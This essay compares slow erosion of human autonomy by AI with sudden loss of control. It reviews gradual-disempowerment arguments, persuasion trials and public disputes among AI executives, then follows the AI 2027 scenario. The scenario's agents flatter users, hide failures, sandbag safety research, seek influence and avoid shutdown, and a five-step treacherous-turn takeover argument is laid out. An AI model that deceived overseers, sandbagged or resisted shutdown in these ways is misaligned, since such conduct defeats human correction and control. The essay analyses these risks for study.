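# Slow Erosion of Human Autonomy or Sudden Loss of Control: Comparing Two Pathways of Harm from AI

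## Two ways people could lose control to AI

Researchers use "loss of control" for outcomes in which people can no longer direct AI systems, or no longer direct their own lives and institutions because AI systems do so in their place. This could happen in two broad ways. In slow erosion, people gradually hand over beliefs, values, skills or influence to AI systems, and no single event marks the loss. In a sudden loss of control, AI systems begin to act outside human control and people cannot regain it. A sudden loss is called a takeover if the systems deliberately gain decisive power over people.

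### How assistants learn and what agents do

Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT by training a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, then refining it in a stage called post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two post-training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training process rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training process rewards answers that developers can check are correct, such as solutions to maths problems or working code. Developers can't check advice about a marriage in this way, so for many questions they rely more on human approval. People generally approve of accurate answers, but they also like being agreed with, so training on approval can produce sycophancy,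 a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer. Extra software lets it plan, act, check the result and act again to pursue a goal, usually one that a user has stated in ordinary language. A chat assistant can affect the world only through the person reading its answers, whereas an agent can run code or make a purchase itself. Either may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that differ from those its developers, users or society intend.

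### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws the clearest contrast between fast and slow paths to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligence (an AI system more capable than people) causes such a catastrophe through abrupt, large-scale events. The accumulative hypothesis is that less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

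The hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it grows. In the decisive case, it starts with one misaligned superintelligence, spreads fast because that system can reach almost everything, and accelerates because nothing is strong enough to correct it. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips acquires computing power, since that helps with almost any goal. The extra computing power makes it more capable, which helps it acquire even more. In the accumulative case, trouble starts in many places with many different AI systems. Each disruption reaches only some parts of society, but the disruptions reinforce one another, and each leaves society less able to absorb the next.

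She illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", whose letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By that year, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become entry points for criminals. Civilisation survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, years of disinformation hamper every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

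In that story, damage accumulates for years, but the fatal collapse comes quickly, after a trigger. Slow erosion also covers outcomes with no collapse. For instance, the gradual disempowerment thesis describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in those areas, without any AI planning it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The example supports her claim that shocks now spread further, but it is weaker evidence for the claim that recovery would be impossible, since societies recovered from the pandemic.

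Jedlička (2026) makes a different, sociological criticism of gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In Kasirzadeh's scenario and the gradual disempowerment literature, Jedlička argues, feedback only ever makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people organise, and they often push back when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom. Citizens do resist surveillance in Kasirzadeh's account, but governments respond with more surveillance, so even resistance feeds the decline. Kasirzadeh concludes only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That seems right, and it means the comparison depends on evidence about how AI systems and people behave.

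### Speed and means

How fast people lose control to AI is a separate question from how they lose it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which borrows a hazard analysis method from safety engineering, treats speed as only one of the ways researchers classify loss of control. It separately lists whether the AI system actively undermines human control or people simply stop exercising oversight, and whether anyone intended the loss. Slow and sudden loss can each happen by either of these means, active undermining or lapsed oversight, which gives four cases.

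| | Through people's minds | Through institutions or machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | A user consults an assistant about every decision and, over years, stops deciding alone | Companies and public offices pass work to AI systems until few people hold a post with any influence |
| **Fast** | An AI system talks a few key people, such as engineers who could shut it down, into helping it | An AI system breaks into outside computer systems and runs where its developers cannot stop it |

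*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that people could stop making their own decisions even if AI is not misaligned. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. Once it reliably makes better choices than a person would, deciding for oneself means accepting worse results, so people hand over more decisions and lose the skill of making them. Krook compares this to conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot.

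*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the institutional version as a chain in which capable AI leads to widespread use, widespread use pushes people out of paid jobs, and people without jobs can no longer afford basic needs. The chain is hard to break at its start because people want capable AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans could also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI badly disrupted something people depend on, such as the food supply.

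Studies of persuasion are most relevant to the two cases that depend on changing people's minds. An AI system that persuades people to release it from human control has to change a few minds a great deal, perhaps only once, and those people may be on their guard. Slow erosion can work through much smaller changes, but they have to occur in very many people and either last or build on one another. A sharp change in opinion after a single conversation that faded within a month would therefore be more worrying for the fast case than for the slow one.

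### Autonomy and the kinds of influence

Autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs, judge what matters and act by their own reasoning and values. Everyone is subject to influence, so autonomy cannot mean freedom from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the problem as distinguishing influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers have not agreed on how to do this.

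Their disagreement affects whether a user who is happy to let an assistant decide still counts as self-governing. On what the entry calls coherentist accounts, people govern themselves as long as their motives fit their own considered attitudes, such as what they want to want, so a contented user can still be self-governing. Other accounts require that people can question their attitudes and change their minds when they find good reason to. A user who has lost that ability is not self-governing, however content they are. On relational accounts, people also need some trust in their own judgement before they can have a point of view that is really theirs. Krook goes further than all of these and holds that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy. This is hard to believe about every decision, since people leave their tax returns to accountants without obvious harm, but it is more persuasive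 for decisions about whom to love or how to vote.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, including honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is a type of manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion instead forcibly restricts a person's choices, and its victims usually know it is happening. Dependence means finding it hard to decide, work or cope without an AI system. It can develop without any attempt at persuasion, so persuasion experiments may miss it.

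Honest persuasion need not reduce autonomy. Suppose an assistant shows a smoker the figures on lung cancer, with sources, and she quits. She could have checked the evidence or ignored it, and it changed her mind only because it held up to her own scrutiny. If she later learned how the assistant had influenced her, she would have no reason to resent it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a similar standard, under which people who talk to AI systems should reach conclusions they would authentically endorse as their own. Whether persuasion reduces autonomy therefore depends on how it works, and a trial that finds a large persuasive effect does not by itself show a loss of autonomy.

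The boundary is blurred. Even true statements can exploit a bias. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses this example and finds no definition that fits every case. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but nagging and guilt trips are seldom hidden. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation takes away autonomy, because manipulated people still make their own choices. One possible reply is that people acting on false information are less able to achieve the goals they have chosen, which is a kind of loss of autonomy.

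Manipulation by AI may also be unintended. An algorithm that tests many notifications and keeps the ones that hold users longest may settle on some that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. For comparing the two pathways, how an influence acts on a person's reasoning matters most, whatever produced it.

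### How to read the trials

A randomised trial assigns people by chance either to receive a treatment, such as a conversation with an AI system, or to join a control group that does not receive it. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference that is too large to be luck comes from the treatment. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such trials with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a model that had covert instructions to argue for one side, while the control group read information cards, and everyone gave a final view. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The result might have been different if the control group had read nothing.

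A percentage-point effect is the difference between two groups on a 0 to 100 scale or in a share of people. For example, if the conversation group moves 12 points towards the AI's position and the control group moves 4, the effect is 8 percentage points. If 40% of one group sign a petition and 30% of the other do, the effect is 10 percentage points. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much answers vary between people. Effects expressed in SDs can be compared across studies that used different scales. If answers have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 8 points is about 0.3 SD. All of these effects are averages, so an effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move.

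Researchers also cannot ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers, so their trials study mild versions of it, usually over minutes or weeks. Records of real conversations cover ordinary life and many more people, but they normally have no control group. Researchers can use these records to measure how often users defer to an assistant, but it is much harder to learn whether the assistant made those users more deferential.

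### Five tests for comparing the pathways

Researchers can't run either pathway from beginning to end as an experiment, but they can study the mechanisms each one needs. The most basic test is whether anyone has observed those mechanisms, rather than only described them in a scenario. This means looking for evidence of people giving up judgement or losing skills in the case of slow erosion, and of AI systems getting past the limits people set in the case of sudden loss of control.

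The next question is how large the effect is, since a real effect can still be too small to matter. Another is whether the effect accumulates over time. Ten conversations that each shift an opinion by one point will shift it by ten points in total if the effects accumulate, but by only about one if each effect fades before the next conversation. Slow erosion depends entirely on this accumulation, while sudden loss of control depends on it much less because one success might be enough.

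The resistance that Jedlička expects can hardly begin until people notice that they are losing control. A break-in may leave traces and alarm the victim. But someone whose judgement is weakening may not notice, because they can only check it using that same judgement. Friends, teachers or employers may see the change first.

The remaining test is whether people can reverse the loss. The definition of sudden loss of control includes this test. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts a scenario as loss of control only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". If an AI system breaks into a network and engineers shut it down the same day, the incident shows how control could be lost but does not meet this definition. Reversing slow erosion depends on whether people can regain lost skills with practice and whether institutions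 still employ people who could take over the work again.

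## The argument that people could lose influence step by step

Slow erosion becomes hard to reverse once institutions no longer employ people who could take the work back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how that might happen. It argues that small improvements in AI could be enough to make people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a final shock of the kind Kasirzadeh describes.

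### Why institutions have served people

The argument starts from the observation that governments and markets broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People keep these institutions responsive partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and thinking, and this dependence restrains them without anyone planning it. A company that treats its staff badly enough can't fill its jobs, and a ruler who lets the population starve soon runs short of soldiers. This restraint is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

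AI that does people's work more cheaply removes the restraint that institutions face when they depend on human workers. It also weakens people's deliberate control over institutions, because people with no wages and no power to strike have less to bargain with. Institutions already reward some results that are bad for people, such as products that are hard to stop using, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees would. Losses of influence in one area then cause losses in another. For example, a company that grows rich by automating can spend the money on lobbying for rules that favour automation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if enough institutions drift this way together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

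Competition drives each of these steps. A manager may want to keep her human staff, but a rival who replaces his with AI can undercut her. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds the premise that owners will let AI systems act with less and less direction, because waiting for a person's approval is slow. He thinks the paper leaves this premise unstated. On his reading, people could lose influence even if no AI systems are misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or conspire.

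In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen challenges the starting premise by asking when humans were ever in control. The question is fair, since even today most of a country's citizens could want a company to switch off a data centre and have no reliable way to make it happen. Mowshowitz replies that no single body ever had control, but that people's decisions, with very unequal weights, still shaped events, and that institutions which failed people badly enough eventually broke down or changed. He admits that dictatorships have served their people terribly while depending on their work. Even so, dictators had to keep their people alive and able to work and fight. The premise therefore holds only in a modest form. Institutions have needed people, and this has limited how badly they can treat them, though often not by much.

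### A state that no longer lives on its citizens' work

Taxation is one example of how losing influence in one area could lead people to lose it in another. Suppose that national income is 100 units, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits, and that the state taxes both at 30%. It collects 18 units from wages and 12 from profits. Companies then replace most of their workers with AI, so wages fall to 20 and profits rise to 80. The state still collects 30 units, but only 6 of them come from wages. Before the change, a general strike would have stopped production and cut off nearly all of the state's revenue. Afterward, the AI systems would keep working during a strike, which would threaten only about a fifth of that revenue.

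This changes the government's incentives. Schools and clinics used to pay for themselves in part, because healthy and educated people earned more and paid more tax. Now the government raises more money by providing cheap electricity for data centres. Officials who want revenue, even to fund pensions, have a reason to side with AI companies when the interests of companies and citizens conflict. They loosen the rules on automation, companies replace more workers, and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages falls again. The state can also use AI in its own offices, police and army, so it needs fewer of the clerks and soldiers who might refuse an order.

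Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their people's work. The comparison gives the loop some historical support, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, most likely because voters already controlled the state when the money arrived. Today's democracies would also enter the loop with elections and courts in place, but nobody knows whether those institutions would last once citizens had lost their economic leverage.

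Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. Many Americans pay no federal income tax and still vote. He thinks ordinary people's influence rests more on their ability to strike, rebel or stop turning up for work. This makes his version of the loop harder to fix. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a progressive tax on AI revenue, whose proceeds the state would pay out to people. Such a tax could replace lost wages, but it would not restore the power to withhold work.

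### Which steps depend on people's minds

The tax loop can run without changing anyone's values or weakening their reasoning. All it takes is for a firm to automate, a worker to lose her job and a finance ministry to change its priorities. This part of the thesis would be just as strong if AI were no more persuasive than a leaflet. Persuasion trials are therefore a poor test of it, and figures on employment, tax revenue and political influence would be better.

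AI could affect how people think by changing culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people as makers of art and as companions. They point out that cultures have always had to keep people alive and productive, since a group whose beliefs stopped it from working would lose out to other groups. Once AI does the work, that pressure disappears, and beliefs that harm people can spread more easily. Companionship also gives AI more personal influence. Someone who talks through her day with an AI companion every evening gives it hundreds of chances a year to affect what she thinks, and she may come to rely less on friends who would have disagreed with her.

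*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replies that people will still choose which culture to consume, and that those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly while others copy people who are flourishing. This seems plausible when the harm is easy to see, such as when a friend stops leaving the house. It is less convincing for a change that affects nearly everyone at once, because there would be few unaffected people to copy.

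People could also lose influence by delegating decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the current law is. The politicians keep their formal powers but leave most of the thinking to AI. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar scenario in which people rely on AI systems they don't understand, and society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without malice on anyone's part (The Washington Times, 2025). Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

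In these accounts people stop making decisions, but they might still be able to start again. Krook argues that they would also lose the ability. Krook assumes that institutions will add to the pressure, because they will come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones. One can imagine an insurer charging a patient more for rejecting the treatment an AI system recommends, which would leave her with both worse results and a higher bill. Krook expects people to lose skills in critical thinking, creativity and caring for others as they practice them less. This would also lead to the economic and political losses, because people who can't judge a policy can't vote freely on it.

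Krook argues that contentment would not make up for lost autonomy, citing American slave owners who claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. The comparison omits an important difference, since slave owners used force and a user can close an app. But closing the app only helps someone who can still manage without it. Krook's case therefore depends on how fast skills fade and whether they return with practice. Krook predicts this loss of skill but does not measure it, although researchers can do so in trials.

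### Would honest AI advisers warn people in time?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* relies heavily on the point that if AI systems were truthful, people could ask them where these changes were leading. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies would have AI advisers more capable than any human expert. If those leaders were about to lose power, their advisers would tell them, and the leaders would have strong reasons to listen.

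One commenter in *Gradual disempowerment*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, responds with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". The law is that an AI system won't make unwise people wise by giving them what they want. Suppose a man would rather not question his religion or think about the distant future. An assistant that respects those wishes is doing what he asked, even if his life goes badly as a result. When a choice has one good and one bad consequence, an assistant can also change which option he prefers, without lying, just by dwelling on one of those consequences.

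Developers could build assistants that insist on telling users unwelcome truths, but the developers would then be deciding which of a user's wishes deserve respect, and users could switch to a more agreeable product. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which this might happen, while trying to make the best case for the thesis it criticises. In that scenario, most people choose assistants that play down long-term risks, and they treat warnings from the minority with better assistants as an attack on their own status.

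Another commenter in the *Gradual disempowerment* discussion replies that people who take good advice would keep their influence. If only 1% of people did so, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but only once. Humanity as a whole may then keep some control, but the other 99% of people could still lose their influence.

Honest advice also solves only the problems that come from ignorance. A chief executive may know that automation is weakening her country's voters and still automate, because her competitors will do so whatever she decides. Good advisers would help most with decisions that a person can carry out alone, but many of the decisions this thesis describes require several people to act together.

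### Owners, voters and a powerful few

People might also keep control through the law, even if they did no work. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that AI systems do not currently earn wages, so if they did all the work, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems did start to earn, competition among huge numbers of them might hold their pay close to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. A sceptic in the *Gradual disempowerment* discussion adds that shareholders already profit from companies they barely understand, and asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by campaigning against an economy that builds gold statues for AI while people starve.

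Mowshowitz thinks ownership would not last, because many people would free their AI systems to act alone, and those systems would beat the ones that wait for instructions. He seems to conflate giving up supervision with giving up profits. Competition pushes owners to stop supervising their AI systems but not to give away the profits, since an owner can let a system trade unsupervised all year and still keep the money. A law that let AI systems own property would change this. One of the paper's co-authors, replying in the *Gradual disempowerment* discussion, expects AI rights to be the most important question and the point where the sceptic's assumptions start to fail.

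But secure ownership protects only those who own something. Everyone else depends on votes, which governments may have less and less reason to heed because of the tax loop. For this reason, several critics accept much of the argument but expect power to end up with a few people rather than with AI systems. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* estimates that if researchers solve alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, a future in which all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A commenter in the *Gradual disempowerment* discussion gives roughly 40% to an outcome like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power, and about 10% to a direct takeover once developers have safeguards in place. These are personal guesses, and they conflict less than they seem to because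 the 40% combines two outcomes that the first estimate separates.

The critique also argues that the thesis still depends on misalignment. It expects AI systems that serve people well to help them stay in charge, while systems that seek power pose the familiar danger of takeover. The remaining possibility is systems that don't seek power but aren't fully truthful or loyal. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* doubts that this middle condition would last, because companies would have millions of very capable AI systems work on alignment. Those systems would be either aligned enough to improve matters or misaligned enough to sabotage the work. But the paper also describes how the condition could persist if buyers liked the flaws. Sycophancy is already such a flaw, since users often reward it.

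The weakest part of the thesis is its claim that every human would lose power, including presidents and the owners of AI companies. There is a much stronger case that most people would. A nurse who owns no shares and holds no public office would lose her influence whether it passed to AI systems or to a few hundred owners, and either could happen without a coup or any other illegal seizure of power.

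### If every AI system shuts down when asked

Slow changes should also be easier to correct than sudden ones such as takeovers and coups, which give society no second chance. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that society can deal with gradual problems as they appear, when it will understand them better and have more capable AI to help.

Even if every AI system switched off whenever its owner asked, people could still lose control permanently if the owners were unwilling or unable to ask.

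A gradual loss of influence could be hard to reverse, partly because switching off AI systems could itself cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for an off switch to work: people must spot the danger in time, be able to reach the machines involved, and stop them without creating a greater hazard. The last condition becomes harder to meet as people depend more on AI. If a hospital's AI system handles drug doses and the staff who used to do it left ten years ago, switching it off could kill patients. Companies that profit from such systems would also lobby to keep them.

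Competition can also keep people from regaining control. Suppose two companies run on AI systems their boards no longer understand, and each company gets a score for how well it does. If both switch their systems off for a year to regain control, each scores 3. If neither does, each scores 1. If only one does, it loses its customers and scores 0, while its rival scores 4. Each board gains a point by leaving its systems on, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of sensible individual choices that leave everyone worse off.

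*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that the real game would have few players and many rounds. Suppose the boards face the same choice every year and, once one breaks an agreement to switch off, the other never cooperates again. The board that breaks it gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 points in every later year. Neither board benefits from cheating as long as both give next year's score at least a third of the weight they give this year's. A handful of governments and AI companies might well give the future that much weight. The agreement would fail, however, if a single year's lead were enough to eliminate a rival, because nobody would be left to retaliate.

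People could also willingly give up the ability to shut AI systems down. Some may grow attached to an AI companion and regard shutting it down as killing it, or come to believe that AI systems have a right to exist. Legislators who agreed could ban arbitrary shutdown. People might still be able to undo a dependence on AI that was only economic, but these changes in attitude could give that dependence legal protection.

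These points show that technical control of each system is not enough, though they do not prove that a gradual loss would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues also consider technical control insufficient, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest requiring human oversight of key decisions and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. Mowshowitz asks what human oversight would achieve if the overseers could not follow the decisions and knew they might lose their jobs for slowing things down.

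People may have less time to correct course than the word "gradual" implies. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd's summary of the thesis, which puts the process at perhaps five to ten years. He also quotes a researcher known as davidad, who expected human extinction to be 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control to be only one to five. Although these are only forecasts, they matter for any plan to fix problems as they appear, because the chance to fix them could pass before the worst harm became visible.

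### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Not everyone thinks people should resist losing influence. Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argued that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. Economic growth often reduces some group's relative power. The industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy, for example, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost their privileges to other people, in a society that still needed human work, so the example offers limited reassurance about a loss that would affect nearly everyone. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues more directly that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

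In the autumn of 2026 this became a public argument among AI companies. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had silently accepted a future in which AI takes growing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry agree because they think this outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture in November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), in which he says he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI. A week before the essay appeared, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who saw rule by a benevolent AI as the only likely future after superintelligence. He didn't prefer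 this future, but he feared human extinction more.

On 25 November the news site Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had come to a similar view. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions, who described a consensus among some staff that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

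Mills linked the view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

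Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro reported that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight, and that Axios stood by its story. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Amodei did not address the earlier remarks about turning decisions over to AI.

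Amodei's rivals had already opposed handing society over to AI, at least in public. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that nobody should accept a "handover", and Altman had called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed AI executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The accusation has some merit, since all of these companies sell products that take over more and more human work. It also applies to Anthropic, which had listed its shares only a week earlier.

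Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks works well for any single decision, but the gradual disempowerment thesis is about the combined effect of many such decisions. Drafting a law and advising a minister on whether to sign it are both tasks. If an AI system does both, and the minister no longer has staff who can check the work, much of governing has passed to AI without anyone choosing this.

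Anthropic faces the same difficulty. The Straits Times reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that the company says each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. Amodei wrote that he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself and that "we may want limits", but he did not say where they should be.

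## The argument for a sudden takeover, followed through the AI 2027 scenario

Amodei has doubts about letting Claude build its own successors, and the best-known story of an AI takeover begins with that step. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a company hands its research to its own AI models, and by mid-2030 their successors have killed nearly everyone. The story adds names and dates to an argument that philosophers and AI researchers had been making in general terms for more than a decade.

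### The argument in five steps

1. Developers build AI agents that outperform people at most tasks and choose their actions to reach goals.
2. Some of these agents are misaligned, because developers can neither set an agent's goals directly nor check what they are.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so these agents have a reason to seek it.
4. While people can still shut them down, the agents behave well and hide what they want.
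5. Once people can no longer stop them, the agents take control and keep it.

Bostrom set out most of this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called the switch from good behaviour to open betrayal the "treacherous turn". In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into premises that readers could weigh separately. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows Carlsmith in treating power as anything that helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of goal. Money is an example, because a system that trades shares and a system that looks for cancer drugs could both do more with a larger budget. Both would also need to stay switched on to do anything.

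Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the most confident version of this view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. It stresses that AI has no reason to stop improving at the human level. In about a year, for example, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Soares does not think an AI would need to hate people to kill them. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

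Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise alone and learn from every game. Politics has no equivalent, so Go is better evidence of rapid progress in skills a computer can check than of rapid progress in governing or deceiving people.

The claim that AI agents would keep seeking power is also open to doubt. Bales guesses that they won't do so insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He also mentions that training might give AI systems firm rules about how they may pursue a goal, or that language models might make it easier to give a system good goals. Leading researchers also disagree about whether AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun has called the idea "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

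### Why AI could gain power without people losing it

Bales points out that an AI system can gain power without taking it from people, because "power" has two meanings. One is the ability to do things, which several people can gain at once. For example, when a researcher cures cancer, she becomes rich and her patients become healthier. The other is power over someone, which one side can have only if the other is subject to it. The argument above gives a reason why AI systems would want the first kind of power, but showing that they would take control of people requires a further step.

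Bales gives some possible reasons. AI systems might want human labour, might want to stop people from shutting them down, or might take land and materials that people need. He then distinguishes three ways people could lose out. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer influences where civilisation goes. A comfortable population could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, much like the contented users Krook describes.

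How far any of this went would depend on the AI's goals and on whether force served them better than trade. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for world government, but one that only has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute would not. War harms even the winner, and people under attack could fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, so an AI might do better by trading with them.

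An AI that is too weak can't control people, and one that is strong enough may not need their labour or fear their resistance. Bales therefore suspects that AI would seek power over people mainly within a middle range of ability, and that range might not exist. He concludes that the most extreme human losses would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

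### How the company in the story loses control

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster, wrote *AI 2027* with others. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of models to speed up AI research. The Chinese government steals one of them, Agent-2, for a rival called DeepCent. When OpenBrain's safety researchers later ask for a pause, its leaders hesitate because they fear losing their lead to China.

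OpenBrain's AI first gains influence because the company's managers come to trust it. In June 2027 they begin to take advice from Agent-3 on how to divide up resources and handle the government. They are sceptical at first, but its short-term advice keeps turning out well. Agent-3 flatters people and covers up some of its failures, but it has no plan to gain power.

In the AI 2027 scenario, by September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, at about 50 times the speed of human thought, and they make a year's worth of progress every week. Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks, but rewarded honesty only where graders could check it. As a result, its goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it gives almost no weight to what people want. It deliberately does poor work on the safety research that might expose it.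 Its technical ability gives it an advantage over OpenBrain, and the company has added to that advantage by trusting Agent-4 with its computer security.

OpenBrain then catches it when Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been trying to fail and the noise interfered. Probes, which detect what a model is processing internally, often pick up concepts of deception and takeover in Agent-4. Someone leaks a memo about this to the New York Times, and the White House sets up a committee of company and government representatives to oversee the project. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

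Agent-4 doesn't need to persuade anyone at this point, because the human members convince themselves to continue. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, DeepCent is only two months behind, and the chief executive offers a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring. In AI 2027's alternative ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, so even in a story about takeover the outcome depends on a decision people could have made differently.

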